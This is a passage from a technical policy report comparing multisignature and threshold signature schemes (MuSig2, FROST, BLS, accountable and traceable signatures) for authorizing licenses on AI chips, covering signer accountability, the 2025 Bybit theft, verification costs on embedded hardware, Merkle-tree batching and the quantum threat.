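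Everyone whose key is part of the combined key must sign, so MuSig2 suits a 3-of-3 rule like Buterin's. It also needs no distributed key generation. For a 3-of-5 rule, a chip would need a combined key for each of the ten possible trios, and the authorizers would have to choose a trio before they started signing. If one of the three dropped out, the other two would have to start again with a replacement.

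The chip could store one hash instead of ten combined keys. Boneh and colleagues' note on public-key aggregation describes how to arrange the keys in a Merkle tree, which hashes each key and then hashes the results together in pairs until only one hash remains. Each license would carry its trio's combined key and up to four hashes, so the chip can check that the key belongs to the tree. This works for small groups, but a 50-of-100 rule would require about 10²⁹ combined keys.

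The original MuSig had two signing rounds, but other researchers found a gap in its security proof. According to *Compact Multi-signatures for Smaller Blockchains*, MuSig's designers then added a third round. MuSig2 returned to two by giving each signer a second nonce. BLS signers don't need these rounds, because someone else can combine their signatures long after they have gone offline.

### Two meanings of "multisignature"

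"Multisignature" usually means a list of signatures in policy papers and in Bitcoin, but in cryptography it usually means one compact signature from a named group. Boldyreva's definition covers both, because it requires only that a verifier can confirm that each named member signed. She calls a list of ordinary signatures the "trivial solution", whose drawback is that the list gets longer and takes more time to check as the number of signers grows.

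A threshold signature confirms only that some large enough group signed, and the authorizers fix the minimum size when they create the key. A multisignature identifies the signers, and the verifier then decides whether that group is acceptable. The chip therefore has to count the 1s in the bitmap, because a signature from A alone is a valid multisignature by a group of one.

Silvio Micali, Kazuo Ohta and Leonid Reyzin used a more precise term, "accountable-subgroup multisignature", for a signature that proves to any verifier which members of a larger group made it. Regulators who ask only for "3-of-5 multisignature control" could receive a FROST or threshold BLS system whose licenses don't identify their signers. They would do better to state whether each license must identify its signers. Even with MuSig2, a license identifies its signers only to someone who knows which keys went into the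 combined key.

### Ethereum, drand and the IETF draft

Both forms of BLS are in daily use. The Ethereum blockchain uses aggregated multisignatures to agree on new blocks. Hundreds of thousands of validators, the computers that vote on blocks, sign their votes with separate keys. Other computers combine the signatures on matching votes and add a bitmap showing who voted. New validators must sign their initial deposits, and these signatures also serve as proofs of possession.

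A phone or other small device can follow the Ethereum blockchain in much the same way that a chip would check licenses. The device stores the public keys of a committee of 512 validators, which changes about once a day. For each new block, it receives one signature and a 512-bit bitmap showing which members signed, multiplies those members' keys, and runs one BLS check. A chip with five authorizers would do the same with far fewer keys.

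The randomness service drand uses threshold BLS. A group of companies, universities and nonprofits called the League of Entropy has run it since 2019. Each member's server signs the current round number with its key share, and a hash of the combined signature becomes a public random number. One of drand's networks publishes a new number every three seconds. Each round must have only one valid signature, because otherwise the members could try several and publish the one they liked best. Drand's speed is weak evidence of how fast regulators could work, since its members have nothing to review before they sign.

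Despite this use, BLS signatures still have no finished internet standard. The IETF posted the fifth version of the draft in June 2022, and Boneh and colleagues posted the sixth only in November 2025. The seventh, dated July 6, 2026, is still a working document of the research group that produced the FROST specification, and it expires on January 7, 2027, unless the group replaces or publishes it. Its appendix of test vectors, the sample inputs and outputs for checking code, is still empty. According to the draft, some existing software also skips a required test that a signature belongs to the right group of curve points, which may allow forgeries.

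A chip maker that offers BLS would therefore have to rely on a draft specification and on software written mainly for blockchains. It could later fix mistakes in firmware, but not in a check built into the chip's circuits. A chip that can already verify Ed25519 signatures can accept licenses signed with FROST without changes, whereas either form of BLS requires new verification code.

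## Proving who authorized a license

Suppose customs inspectors find 10,000 smuggled AI chips running on one valid license that lists all their device IDs. All five authorizers deny approving it. Some of them may be lying, someone may have stolen their keys, or they may have signed the license without realizing what was in it.

"Accountability" can mean finding out who made a signing session fail, proving to outsiders whose keys approved a license, or showing that the signers knew what they were approving, so a system described as accountable may or may not help the inspectors. FROST's check on partial signatures only identifies who made a session fail. It does not help here because the session that produced this license succeeded.

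### Ten possible trios

How much the inspectors can learn from the license depends on how the authorizers sign.

| Signing method | What the license shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature list, or aggregated BLS with a bitmap | The keys of A, C and E signed it | Whether A, C and E knew |
| FROST or threshold BLS | Someone had the use of at least three shares | Which of the ten trios they came from |
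| Reconstructed key | Someone had the whole key | Whether any authorizer took part |

Inspectors can see from a signature list which three offices to visit first, but with FROST they have to treat all five alike. In the earlier toy run, A, B and C used nonces that added up to 11 and produced the signature (14, 12). Any other trio whose nonces add up to 11 produces the same signature, and each trio has 289 ways to reach that total, so the signature makes no trio more likely than another. Poelstra (2015), in *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, calls such signatures "signer indistinguishable". Threshold BLS hides the signers just as well, because each license has only one valid signature and all ten trios would produce it. An investigator who seized all five shares still could not narrow the list. Each authorizer belongs to six of the ten trios, so without other evidence there is a 60 percent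 chance that any given authorizer signed.

One person could have signed this particular license without combining the three shares. If A, C and E once pooled their shares, each of them could have kept a copy of the whole key and signed alone ever since. A dishonest dealer could also have kept a copy and done the same.

Of the three schemes, a reconstructed key leaves the most suspects, because anyone who has had access to the signing machine since its first use could have signed the license. The license does not show that even one authorizer approved it.

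### Accountable-subgroup multisignatures

Writing the signers' names into a license before signing it with FROST does not prove who authorized it. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) explains that the people who sign also choose which names to write. Under a 3-of-6 rule, three members could sign and name the other three. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any two groups of three share at least one member, so at least one of the named members must have signed, but nobody could tell which one.

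Micali and colleagues wanted a signature that proves to anyone, without a trusted third party, exactly who signed and that each signer endorsed the message. They start with a list of signatures in which each member signs the message together with the names of all the co-signers.

The addition matters because whoever collects the signatures could otherwise leave some out. Suppose A, B, C and E all sign the license for the 10,000 chips, but B would rather not take responsibility. B can ask the collector to omit its signature if three others sign. The license then names only A, C and E, and B appears not to have been involved. Micali and colleagues call such a collector a "guardian angel". If every signer has to sign the full list of names, the collector can't drop anyone. But the authorizers then have to agree on the trio in advance, and if E drops out, A and C must sign again with E's replacement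 on the list. An ordinary signature list avoids this, but it doesn't show that the people it leaves out didn't sign.

Their own scheme compresses the list into one signature that is as short as an ordinary Schnorr signature and only slightly slower to check. Signing takes three rounds of messages. They proved that an attacker who can read and alter every message and take over members at any time can't produce a signature that names an honest member who never agreed to sign that message with those co-signers. The proof assumes that the discrete logarithm problem is hard and that the hash function behaves randomly. The chip also needs the authorizers' genuine public keys, because a signature under a false key for E would lead the inspectors to the wrong office.

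Signatures that require a minimum number of signers and show who signed are widely used in finance, according to Boneh, Partap and Rotem's *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*. Bitcoin's signature lists are the simplest example.

### Should a license name its signers?

The main argument for naming signers is deterrence. Micali and colleagues give the example of senior corporate officers who can enrich themselves by signing away the company's assets, and who would do so more often if they had a mathematical guarantee of anonymity. Similarly, a license for 10,000 smuggled chips could be worth a great deal to a smuggler, and an official who sells one takes a smaller risk if four other offices are equally suspect.

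Knowing who signed also makes an audit practical. The inspectors can compare the records of A, C and E, check their machines for signs of key theft, and ask their staff what they saw on their screens. The other authorizers can then remove the culprit, whereas with an anonymous signature they might have to replace everyone.

One argument against naming the signers is that it exposes them to bribery and coercion. A briber can wait to see A's name on the license before paying, and a powerful government can punish A for approving a rival's chips. FROST and threshold BLS hide who signed, but they protect A less than a secret ballot protects a voter, because A can still give its partial signature to a briber, who can check it against the public counterpart of A's share. A government that can put pressure on A can demand the same evidence. Hiding the signers therefore protects A mainly from people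 who see only the finished license.

A thief can also use the signers' names to learn whose keys to steal. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), point out that the threshold can be worth hiding too. If an organization divides a web server's key among several machines, hiding the threshold keeps attackers from knowing how many they have to break into. A licensing body can't keep its threshold secret if a public treaty or law states its voting rule.

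Naming the authorizers is better if the main worry is that officials will sell licenses, but anonymity is more useful if some authorizers are small states that would be afraid to vote honestly in public.

### Hiding signers from everyone except a tracer

Boneh and Komlo designed a compromise that they call TAPS, for "threshold, accountable and private signature". The public can't see who signed, but a tracer with a secret key can find out. In their general method, a license goes through these steps:

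1. The authorizers produce a signature that identifies them, such as a signature list.
2. A combiner encrypts this signature with the tracer's public key.
3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the encrypted text contains valid signatures from enough authorizers without revealing which ones.
4. The combiner signs the whole package with a key of its own.

The chip checks the proof and the combiner's signature. If the license later turns out to be fraudulent, the tracer decrypts the original signature and identifies who signed it.

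Proving facts about an encrypted signature takes a lot of computation, so Boneh and Komlo also built a faster version from Schnorr signatures. Its signature has the usual two parts, *R* and *z*. The combiner leaves *R* readable, because it reveals nothing about the signers, and encrypts only *z*. The tracer's key recovers *g*^*z*. The tracer then looks for the trio whose combined public key, *PK*, satisfies the ordinary Schnorr equation:

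*g*^*z* = *R* · *PK*^*c*

In the earlier example with separate keys, A, B and D had the private keys 9, 2 and 5, and their combined public key was 66. If they sign with *R* = 14 and *c* = 5, the right-hand side is 14 × 66⁵, which is 81 modulo 103. The tracer decrypts the license, gets 81, and tries each trio. If C's and E's private keys are 3 and 14, then A, C and E would have given 93, and B, C and E would have given 61. Only A, B and D give 81. With ten trios, this takes almost no time. For large groups, the combiner adds encrypted data that lets the tracer read the signers' names directly.

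Boneh and Komlo proved that even a corrupt quorum that has the combiner's key and the tracing key can't produce a valid license that is untraceable or that traces to an authorizer who didn't sign it. Their result assumes that the underlying Schnorr scheme and the zero-knowledge proof are secure.

This protection makes licenses larger. With five authorizers, the scheme's formulas give a signature of 24 numbers. At 32 bytes each, that is 768 bytes, plus the combiner's own signature, compared with 192 bytes for three Ed25519 signatures. A chip would need new code to check the proof. The combiner has to sign every license, so it could stop the chips by refusing. A thief who stole its key could expose the signers but could not forge licenses.

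Someone also has to hold the tracing key. That person could publish it, letting anyone identify the signers of every license, or destroy it, so that nobody could ever identify them. Micali and colleagues had pointed out the risk of destruction in an older kind of anonymous signature that relied on a trusted manager, since anyone who wanted to escape responsibility could destroy the manager's computer. Boneh and Komlo suggest locking the key away until someone needs it, or splitting it among several parties. The authorizers would be a poor choice to hold the pieces because the three suspects in a 3-of-5 system could refuse to help, whereas courts or auditors would have less reason to refuse.

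Later designs try to limit the tracer's power. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, split both combining and tracing among several parties. They objected that the original scheme assumes an honest combiner and an honest tracer, and keeps no official record of tracing. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds witnesses to the tracing, because a tracer in the original scheme can act without restraint. These limits matter to a small state that hides its votes from a powerful neighbor, because an official working for that neighbor could otherwise trace licenses unnoticed and reveal how the state voted.

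### Session logs and public logs

If FROST signers want a record, the license doesn't have to name them, because the coordinator knows who signed and can keep a log. Boneh and Komlo considered such a log but rejected it because a malicious quorum could persuade the combiner to omit an entry or delete it later. FROST signers can also bypass the coordinator by exchanging their messages directly. Inspectors investigating the smuggled chips would probably find a log entry for every honest license but none for the license those chips used.

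A log can also contain false evidence. Suppose it shows partial signatures from A, B and C, all of which pass the usual check. Three shares determine the whole parabola, so A, B and D can combine their shares, 15, 16 and 14, to calculate that C's share is 10 and then produce C's partial signature themselves. To make the log trustworthy, each authorizer would have to sign its own log entries with a separate, ordinary key that the others can't calculate.

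A corrupt quorum could still skip the log entry, but the chip could prevent this by rejecting any license that hasn't been logged. Web browsers already do something similar. After the DigiNotar attack, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Chrome and other browsers reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from such logs, so an attacker can't easily use a forged certificate in secret.

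For chip licenses, a public log could work like this:

1. The authorizers produce the license with FROST, and each one also signs an approval with its ordinary key.
2. The owner sends the license and the approvals to the log's operator, who checks that there are at least three.
3. The operator adds them to a Merkle tree, the structure of hashes described earlier, and signs its new top hash.
4. The chip checks the license, the operator's signature, and a short chain of hashes proving that the license is in the tree.

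With a million licenses in the tree, the chain has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Each authorizer could compare the public entries with its own records every day. If the license for the 10,000 chips had been among them, at least two authorizers would have seen an unfamiliar entry at their next check, without waiting for customs to find the chips.

However, an offline chip can't check whether the log is public, only that the operator signed the top hash. A corrupt quorum that also controlled the operator could keep a second, secret log. Requiring receipts from two or three independent operators would make this harder, but any operator whose receipt is required could block licenses. A public log would also show competitors who is buying chips and how many. The operator could publish only a hash of each entry combined with a random number that the authorizers know, but outsiders would then have to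 rely on the authorizers to learn what the entries contain.

### Proving that an authorizer did not sign

Honest authorizers will want to prove their innocence. If the license carries a list of signatures without B's name, that is fairly good evidence that B didn't sign, though a collector might have dropped B's signature. With FROST, B can only deny having signed, unless it can produce, from every device that holds its key, the evidence that Petrie and Aarne called for in *Technical Options*.

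A counter could be one form of evidence. Suppose B's signing module puts a serial number into everything it signs, and the count now stands at 5,000. If B can produce all 5,000 signed messages and the disputed license isn't among them, the module didn't sign it. But B probably has a backup of the key in a second module, which needs a counter and a full set of records too.

*Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses serial numbers differently, to stop an authorizer from secretly approving two conflicting things. It describes an arrangement in which firmware contains the rules for using AI chips, and each version expires after a few months. All of the approving states must sign a new version. If they can't agree, a smaller number of states, perhaps just one, can extend the old version so that the chips don't shut down.

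A state could abuse this by publicly signing a stricter version along with everyone else, and then secretly signing an extension of the old one for its own data centers. The chips there would have no way to know that a new version exists. Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies:

- **More signatures for an extension.** The state would need accomplices. But if there are only three approvers and an extension takes two of them, any two could threaten to let the chips shut down unless the third gives in to their demands.
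- **Remote checks of the firmware version.** Chips could report which version they run. A state could claim that some chips were lost in transit when it had actually moved them to a secret data center.
- **Signing hardware that refuses to contradict itself.** Each approver's private key would sit in a secure processor that numbers or dates every approval, and refuses to sign one that conflicts with an earlier one.

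The details of the signing hardware are left to further research. Backups are a problem because two devices with the same key could each sign one of two conflicting messages unless they share a record of what they have signed.

The voting rule can also help. If an update and an extension each need three of five authorizers, at least one authorizer must sign both, because any two groups of three out of five overlap. When both documents are discovered, signature lists show who that was. Threshold signatures prove only that someone signed both, so every authorizer can blame the others.

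### The Bybit theft

None of these methods shows that the signers understood what they signed. On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though the wallet required three signatures and received three valid ones. The thieves changed what the signers saw, so they didn't need to steal a signing key.

Bybit's staff approved transfers through a website run by Safe, which makes software for wallets with several signers. The attack began on February 4, when a Safe developer downloaded a project disguised as a stock investment simulator, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers took over the developer's laptop and hijacked active login sessions for Safe's Amazon cloud account, bypassing its multi-factor authentication. On February 19 they apparently replaced part of the website's code,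 according to Richardson (2025), who reported the investigators' findings for the cryptocurrency news site The Daily Hodl.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, took the malicious code apart for the security company NCC Group. It worked in five steps:

1. Check whether the visitor is using Bybit's wallet, and behave normally for everyone else.
2. Save a copy of the transfer that the signer intends to approve.
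3. Replace it with a transaction that gives the attackers control of the wallet.
4. Send the replacement to the signer's device for signing.
5. Put the saved copy back, with the signature on the replacement attached to it.

Rivas and colleagues inferred that the website showed all the signers the transfer they expected. The signers' hardware devices may have displayed the real transaction, but mostly as long strings of digits that a person can't interpret. The most important difference was one field, which had changed from 0 to 1 and let outside code run with the wallet's own powers. Even a careful signer might have accepted the 1, because Bybit had approved a genuine transaction with the same setting in January.

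The investigators agree on where the attack came from. Bybit said that two security companies, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a break-in on its systems, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation also traced the attack to the developer's machine. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that Sygnia confirmed the malicious code from copies stored by the Chrome browser. The attackers had removed the code from the website two minutes after the theft. Exactly what appeared on each signer's device is less certain.

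The Block described a similar, earlier theft of $50 million from Radiant, a cryptocurrency lending service, in which developers' infected laptops showed them Safe's familiar website while their devices signed malicious transactions in the background.

The same thing could explain the license for the 10,000 chips. A, C and E may each have seen a routine renewal for ten chips on a shared licensing website, while their devices signed something else. The signature list would then show the right keys, and all five denials would be honest. Neither FROST nor a tracer would have prevented this. A public log would have revealed the license, but only after the three had signed it.

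Chip licenses should be easier to check than Bybit's transactions, because they contain only a few simple fields, such as device IDs and an allowance. A signing device could display these in plain language. But nobody can read a million licenses, so each authorizer would need software that reads the exact text to be signed and summarizes how many chips it covers, who owns them and how long they may run. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked transactions against fixed policies might have stopped the Bybit theft. An authorizer's version could reject any license for a chip that isn't in the authorizer's own register of legal owners.

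This software should come from different developers and run on separate machines. Bybit required three people to approve, but all of them relied on one website. Each authorizer's device could also sign and store the summary it displayed. If A later denied approving the license, the inspectors could at least see whether A's screen had shown ten chips or 10,000, unless someone had also tampered with the device.

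## The cost of checking and issuing licenses

Even on a slow processor, checking three signatures instead of one takes a chip only about a fifth of a second longer. That delay is negligible if firmware does the check once a day. The extra checking matters more if it has to finish while the chip starts up, or if it has to fit into a small circuit that is repeated thousands of times on the chip. With thousands of these circuits, the authorizers also have far more to sign.

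### Bytes, milliseconds and code

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the designs need this much space:

| | One Ed25519 signature, such as FROST produces | List of three Ed25519 signatures | One BLS signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bytes per license | 64 | 192, plus the signers' names | 48 or 96 |
| Public key bytes on the chip | 32 | 160 | 96 or 48 if threshold, 240 if aggregated |

Even a small processor can spare a few hundred bytes, so time matters more. STMicroelectronics timed its own cryptographic software on the STM32L476, an ordinary microcontroller. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) gives times for a more compact program on the nRF52840, a processor for small wireless devices. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security processors with dedicated circuits for signature arithmetic. OpenTitan's cycle counts come from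 its *Introduction to OTBN*, which used a simulator, and Caliptra's come from CHIPS Alliance, which publishes it. For BLS, zkmcu's *Benchmarks* lists the time for one pairing on a Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W, a hobbyist board with two types of processor core. The table doubles that time because a BLS check takes two pairings.

| Signature | Processor and clock speed | One check | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
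| Ed25519, software | STM32L476, 80 MHz | 80–92 ms | 240–276 ms |
| ECDSA on P-256, software | STM32L476, 80 MHz | 83–95 ms | 249–285 ms |
| ECDSA on P-256, compact software | nRF52840, 64 MHz | 313 ms | 939 ms |
| ECDSA on P-256, dedicated circuit | OpenTitan, 100 MHz | 4.2 ms | 12.6 ms |
| ECDSA on P-384, dedicated circuit | Caliptra, 400 MHz | 3.1 ms | 9.2 ms |
| BLS, software | Pico 2 W, Arm core, 150 MHz | about 1,200 ms | One is enough |
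| BLS, software | Pico 2 W, RISC-V core, 150 MHz | about 4,000 ms | One is enough |

These processors differ too much for an exact comparison, but Boneh and colleagues give times for both kinds of signature on a typical laptop. Checking an ECDSA signature takes 79 microseconds, and checking a BLS signature takes 2,700, about as long as 34 ECDSA checks. Aggregated BLS therefore saves a chip time only if more than about 34 authorizers sign each license. With three signers, checking a list of separate ECDSA signatures is about eleven times faster.

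Three checks need hardly more code than one, because the chip runs the same code three times. STMicroelectronics' software takes 12 to 14 kilobytes for ECDSA checks and 14 to 16 for Ed25519. The compact program on the nRF52840 takes 6.5 kilobytes but needs almost three times as many clock cycles. Checking a list of signatures takes more code if each authorizer chooses its own algorithm. A chip supporting ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA would need about 33 kilobytes of STMicroelectronics' code, or less if the three share some of it.

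Pairings also need more working memory. An ECDSA check on the STM32L476 uses one or two kilobytes. In zkmcu's tests, checking a zero-knowledge proof with several pairings used about 99 kilobytes. A BLS signature check is simpler, but would still be a tight fit for the first OpenTitan chip, whose cryptographic accelerator has four kilobytes of data memory.

### When a chip has to hurry

An 80 MHz chip that checks three Ed25519 signatures once a day takes about a quarter of a second to do so. Even a BLS check in software takes only a second or so. For this kind of license, exposure of the key and proof of who signed are much better reasons than checking time to prefer one scheme over another.

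A device has less time to check signatures during startup. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives a limit of 120 milliseconds from power-on to the end of secure boot for devices that connect through PCIe, the usual connection for AI accelerator cards. OpenTitan's developers aim for 100 milliseconds, or ten million clock cycles at 100 MHz, during which the chip must also verify two stages of its own firmware. Three ECDSA checks on OpenTitan's accelerator would take about 1.3 million of those cycles. On the STM32L476, one ECDSA check would take nearly all of the 100 milliseconds, and a BLS check on the Pico would take about ten times the limit.

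A chip can avoid this deadline by checking its license later. In Petrie's firmware design, the check comes after secure boot, so the chip could report to the computer that it is ready but refuse to do any calculations until it has a valid license. The deadline would still apply if several authorizers had to sign the firmware itself.

Code in a chip's boot ROM, the permanent memory the chip reads first, has to be right from the start because nobody can update it. OpenTitan's boot ROM uses RSA code that researchers have mathematically proved correct. A designer who put BLS in the ROM would want the same proof for the BLS code, which is longer and newer. Checking more than one signature at startup is not unusual, though. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* requires support for hybrid signatures, which combine ECDSA with a second, unrelated scheme.

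### Licensing thousands of circuits

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* makes the most demanding proposal. It spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip, and each block needs its own license. The blocks are spread out because a firmware check happens in one place, where a single well-timed electrical glitch might defeat it. The design is meant to resist a secret project that has a billion dollars and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

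Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number as its chip challenge.
3. A small controller on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizers.
4. The authorizers return a signed license for each number.
5. The block verifies its license with a public key that the chip maker has built into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
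6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

Each block has to do a job the chip can't work without. For example, a block might route data, sending packets left if their address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. To make the chip usable again, someone would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Engineers measure the size of such circuits in gates, the basic units of digital logic, which take roughly four transistors each. Under the proposal's assumptions, checking ECDSA signatures takes about 9,000 gates, and a whole block has just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

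The 9,000-gate figure is optimistic. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, by Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter, whose processor has 8,958 gates but uses a small 163-bit curve. Finding a private key on such a curve takes about 2⁸¹ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for P-256 or Ed25519. That is weak protection for a key that a hostile state would want to break. Published circuits for 192-bit curves of a more common type have 12,000 to 23,000 gates. Even at 23,000 gates per block, ten thousand blocks would take up only about 1.2 percent of an H100, so the higher gate count doesn't rule out the proposal.

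### Extra time or extra area

A block can check three signatures with one circuit by loading A's public key and checking A's signature, then doing the same for C and E. It must store five public keys instead of one, which takes 1,024 more bits of permanent memory, and it needs a few more bits to record whose signatures it has counted. At about one transistor per bit, this adds roughly 3 percent to a block of 40,000 transistors.

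The extra time is also small. The slowest part of an ECDSA check is multiplying points on the curve, which appears in this report's examples as raising a number to a power. Wenger and Hutter's processor needs 285,000 cycles for each multiplication, and a check takes two. Three checks would therefore take about 1.7 million cycles, or 1.7 milliseconds at 1 GHz, twice a day.

A circuit for ECDSA can't check a BLS signature, even with more time, because pairings require different arithmetic on larger numbers. On BLS12-381, the curve that most BLS software uses, one pairing produces twelve 381-bit numbers, and the circuit has to store many such values during the computation. *A Low-Power BLS12-381 Pairing Crypto-Processor for Internet-of-Things Security Applications* (2022) presents the first processor designed for pairings on this curve in small connected devices. To illustrate the scale, suppose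 a pairing circuit had 100,000 gates and 16 kilobytes of memory.

On-chip memory normally uses six transistors per bit, which would bring the total to about 1.2 million transistors. Ten thousand copies would use about 12 billion transistors, or 15 percent of the number in an H100, and a thousand copies would use 1.5 percent. The 2022 processor includes defenses against attackers who try to read secrets from its power use. A license check handles only public information, so leaving out these defenses would be safe and save some area. But for ten thousand copies to stay within 1 percent of an H100's transistors, each could use at most 80,000, which is fewer than two kilobytes of memory need.

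Pairing hardware can also be made smaller if it runs more slowly. *Efficient Pairings and ECC for Embedded Systems* (Unterluggauer and Wenger, 2014) describes a design based on the Arm Cortex-M0+, a very small processor, that computes a pairing in under a second. A security block could wait that long, but each block would then need its own processor, with memory for a program and its data.

The circuit's area matters only when a chip contains many copies of it. OpenTitan's accelerator has roughly 610,000 gates, judging by lowRISC's figures for its planned expansion. One copy would occupy 0.003 percent of an H100, and ten thousand would occupy 30 percent. Any of the schemes would therefore suit a chip with a single license checker, but there is good reason to avoid BLS on a chip with thousands of them.

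The block designer could also replace ECDSA with a Schnorr signature scheme such as Ed25519. Both use the same kind of elliptic-curve arithmetic, so their circuits should be similar in size. The authorizers could then use FROST to give each block a single signature to check, without the difficulties of threshold ECDSA.

### Signing 23,000 licenses a second

A million chips with a thousand blocks each would need the two billion licenses a day mentioned earlier, or about 23,000 a second. Three of the five signers must approve each license. Each signer would sign about 14,000 times a second if all five shared the work equally, or about 23,000 times a second if A, B and C did all of it.

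Ordinary computers can sign licenses at this rate. Boneh and colleagues give a laptop time of 37 microseconds per ECDSA signature, so one processor core could sign 27,000 times a second. BLS signing takes ten times as long, so an authorizer would need nine cores. Protected hardware is slower. Caliptra's circuit makes 428 signatures a second on the larger P-384 curve, so an authorizer using these circuits would need 55, each with access to the same key.

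Joint signing takes more work per license. Gallay, Duc and Vizár tested joint signing on an nRF52840 at 64 MHz in *Threshold Signatures for Embedded Platforms*. By their formulas, a signature by three signers takes 0.37 seconds of computing with FROST and 2.1 seconds with threshold BLS, though BLS signers avoid FROST's two rounds. With FROST, an authorizer who helped sign every license would have to protect four billion nonces a day, two for each license.

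Sending the licenses takes little bandwidth. Three signatures for each of two billion licenses a day add up to 384 gigabytes, or 4.4 megabytes a second worldwide. Each chip also has to send out its random numbers, about 10 kilobytes at a time according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Operators of isolated data centers may object because a tampered chip could hide stolen data in numbers that are supposed to be random.

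People can't review licenses at this rate. Someone who read one license a second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so each authorizer that signed every license would need about 70,000 readers. Servers would have to approve licenses by rule. Petrie's firmware design already allows for this, since the regulator uses its key to sign requests from pre-authorized chips immediately. Officials would decide which owners and chips belong on the approved list, and the servers would sign whatever the list permitted. To stop a particular owner, an authorizer would have to change its own copy of the list.

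The rule also lacks information it needs, because a random number does not reveal which chip produced it. An owner could therefore request licenses for a smuggler's blocks along with its own. The server can limit each owner to the number of licenses its registered chips use, but an owner who left 500 chips idle could still pass those chips' licenses to 500 smuggled ones.

A variant of the block solves this by replacing the random number with a permanent block ID and a counter. The server can then match each license to its block. The authorizers can also work out the next counter values themselves and sign licenses in advance, instead of keeping their keys in use all day. But each block needs permanent memory for its counter, about 2,000 one-way bits for daily licenses over five years.

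### One signature for a whole batch

A Merkle tree, the structure of hashes that public logs use, lets the authorizers approve any number of licenses with one signature each:

1. A server collects the licenses that are due and hashes them in pairs, level by level, up to one top hash.
2. Three authorizers check the batch and sign the top hash.
3. The server sends each block its license, the signatures and the neighboring hash from every level of the tree.
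4. The block hashes its license, combines the result with each neighboring hash in turn, and checks that it arrives at the hash that the authorizers signed.

A tree for two billion licenses has 31 levels, since 2³¹ is about 2.1 billion. Each license therefore comes with 31 hashes of 32 bytes, or 992 bytes, but the three authorizers make a total of three signatures a day instead of six billion.

A block can process the hashes one after another, so it never has to store the whole chain. On STMicroelectronics' microcontroller, SHA-256 takes 116 microseconds to hash a pair of hashes, so 31 pairs take 3.6 milliseconds, far less than one signature check. On OpenTitan's accelerator, the 31 pairs would take about half as long as an ECDSA check. *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024) reports that the hashing in its Merkle-tree scheme took negligible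 time compared with the signatures, on processors from a desktop computer to a Raspberry Pi.

The main cost is waiting for the batch to close:

| A new batch every | Licenses in the batch | Bytes of hashes per license | Signatures per authorizer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 23,000 | 480 | 86,400 |
| Minute | 1.4 million | 672 | 1,440 |
| Hour | 83 million | 864 | 24 |
| Day | 2 billion | 992 | 1 |

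A running chip can keep working while it waits for a daily batch, because its blocks can request new licenses before their allowances run out. After a restart, all the blocks have an allowance of zero, so the chip would stand idle for twelve hours on average. The authorizers could put routine renewals into a daily batch and run a batch every second for restarts, but they would then have to keep a key online for the fast batches.

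Another option is a separate tree for each chip. All of a chip's blocks need licenses at about the same time, so no chip has to wait for another. The tree's ten levels add 320 bytes to each license. Each authorizer signs at most two million times a day, or 23 times a second, which protected hardware can easily do. FROST signers would need a thousandth as many nonces. Batching will help even more with quantum-resistant signatures, which are much larger.

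An authorizer takes a risk if it signs a top hash without seeing the numbers underneath. Before signing, its own server should receive every number in the batch, which comes to 32 gigabytes a day for two billion licenses, and rebuild the tree. If one tree covers the whole world, an authorizer that objects to a single owner has to reject everyone's licenses or ask for a new tree. With one tree per owner, it can refuse that owner alone, and its staff could review a daily summary of each owner's chips.

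Buterin's weekly message for all chips reduces the work to three signatures a week, on a text that officials can read. But one message can't contain a different random number for each block. The blocks would instead have to store the latest week they had accepted in permanent memory, so that owners couldn't reuse old messages. An owner could still leave a chip switched off for ten weeks and save the messages. If the authorizers then declared a pause, the owner could feed the chip the saved messages in order and run it for ten more weeks.

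## Signatures that resist quantum computers

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes hardwiring the public key into each chip's circuits, which fixes the signature algorithm for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading AI chips takes one to four years. Once a newer generation goes on sale, the older one stays useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A circuit that engineers start designing now could still be checking licenses in the mid-2030s, and by then someone may have a quantum computer large enough to forge them.

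Schnorr, ECDSA and BLS signatures depend on the private key *s* being hard to work out from *g*^*s*. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that works it out by finding a repeating pattern. In the earlier example, the generator is 64 and the public key is 34, which is 64⁷. The value of 64^*a* / 34^*b* therefore stays the same whenever *a* rises by 7 and *b* rises by 1. A quantum computer can find the spacing of these repetitions even among 256-bit numbers, and the spacing reveals the private key. A version of the same algorithm breaks RSA.

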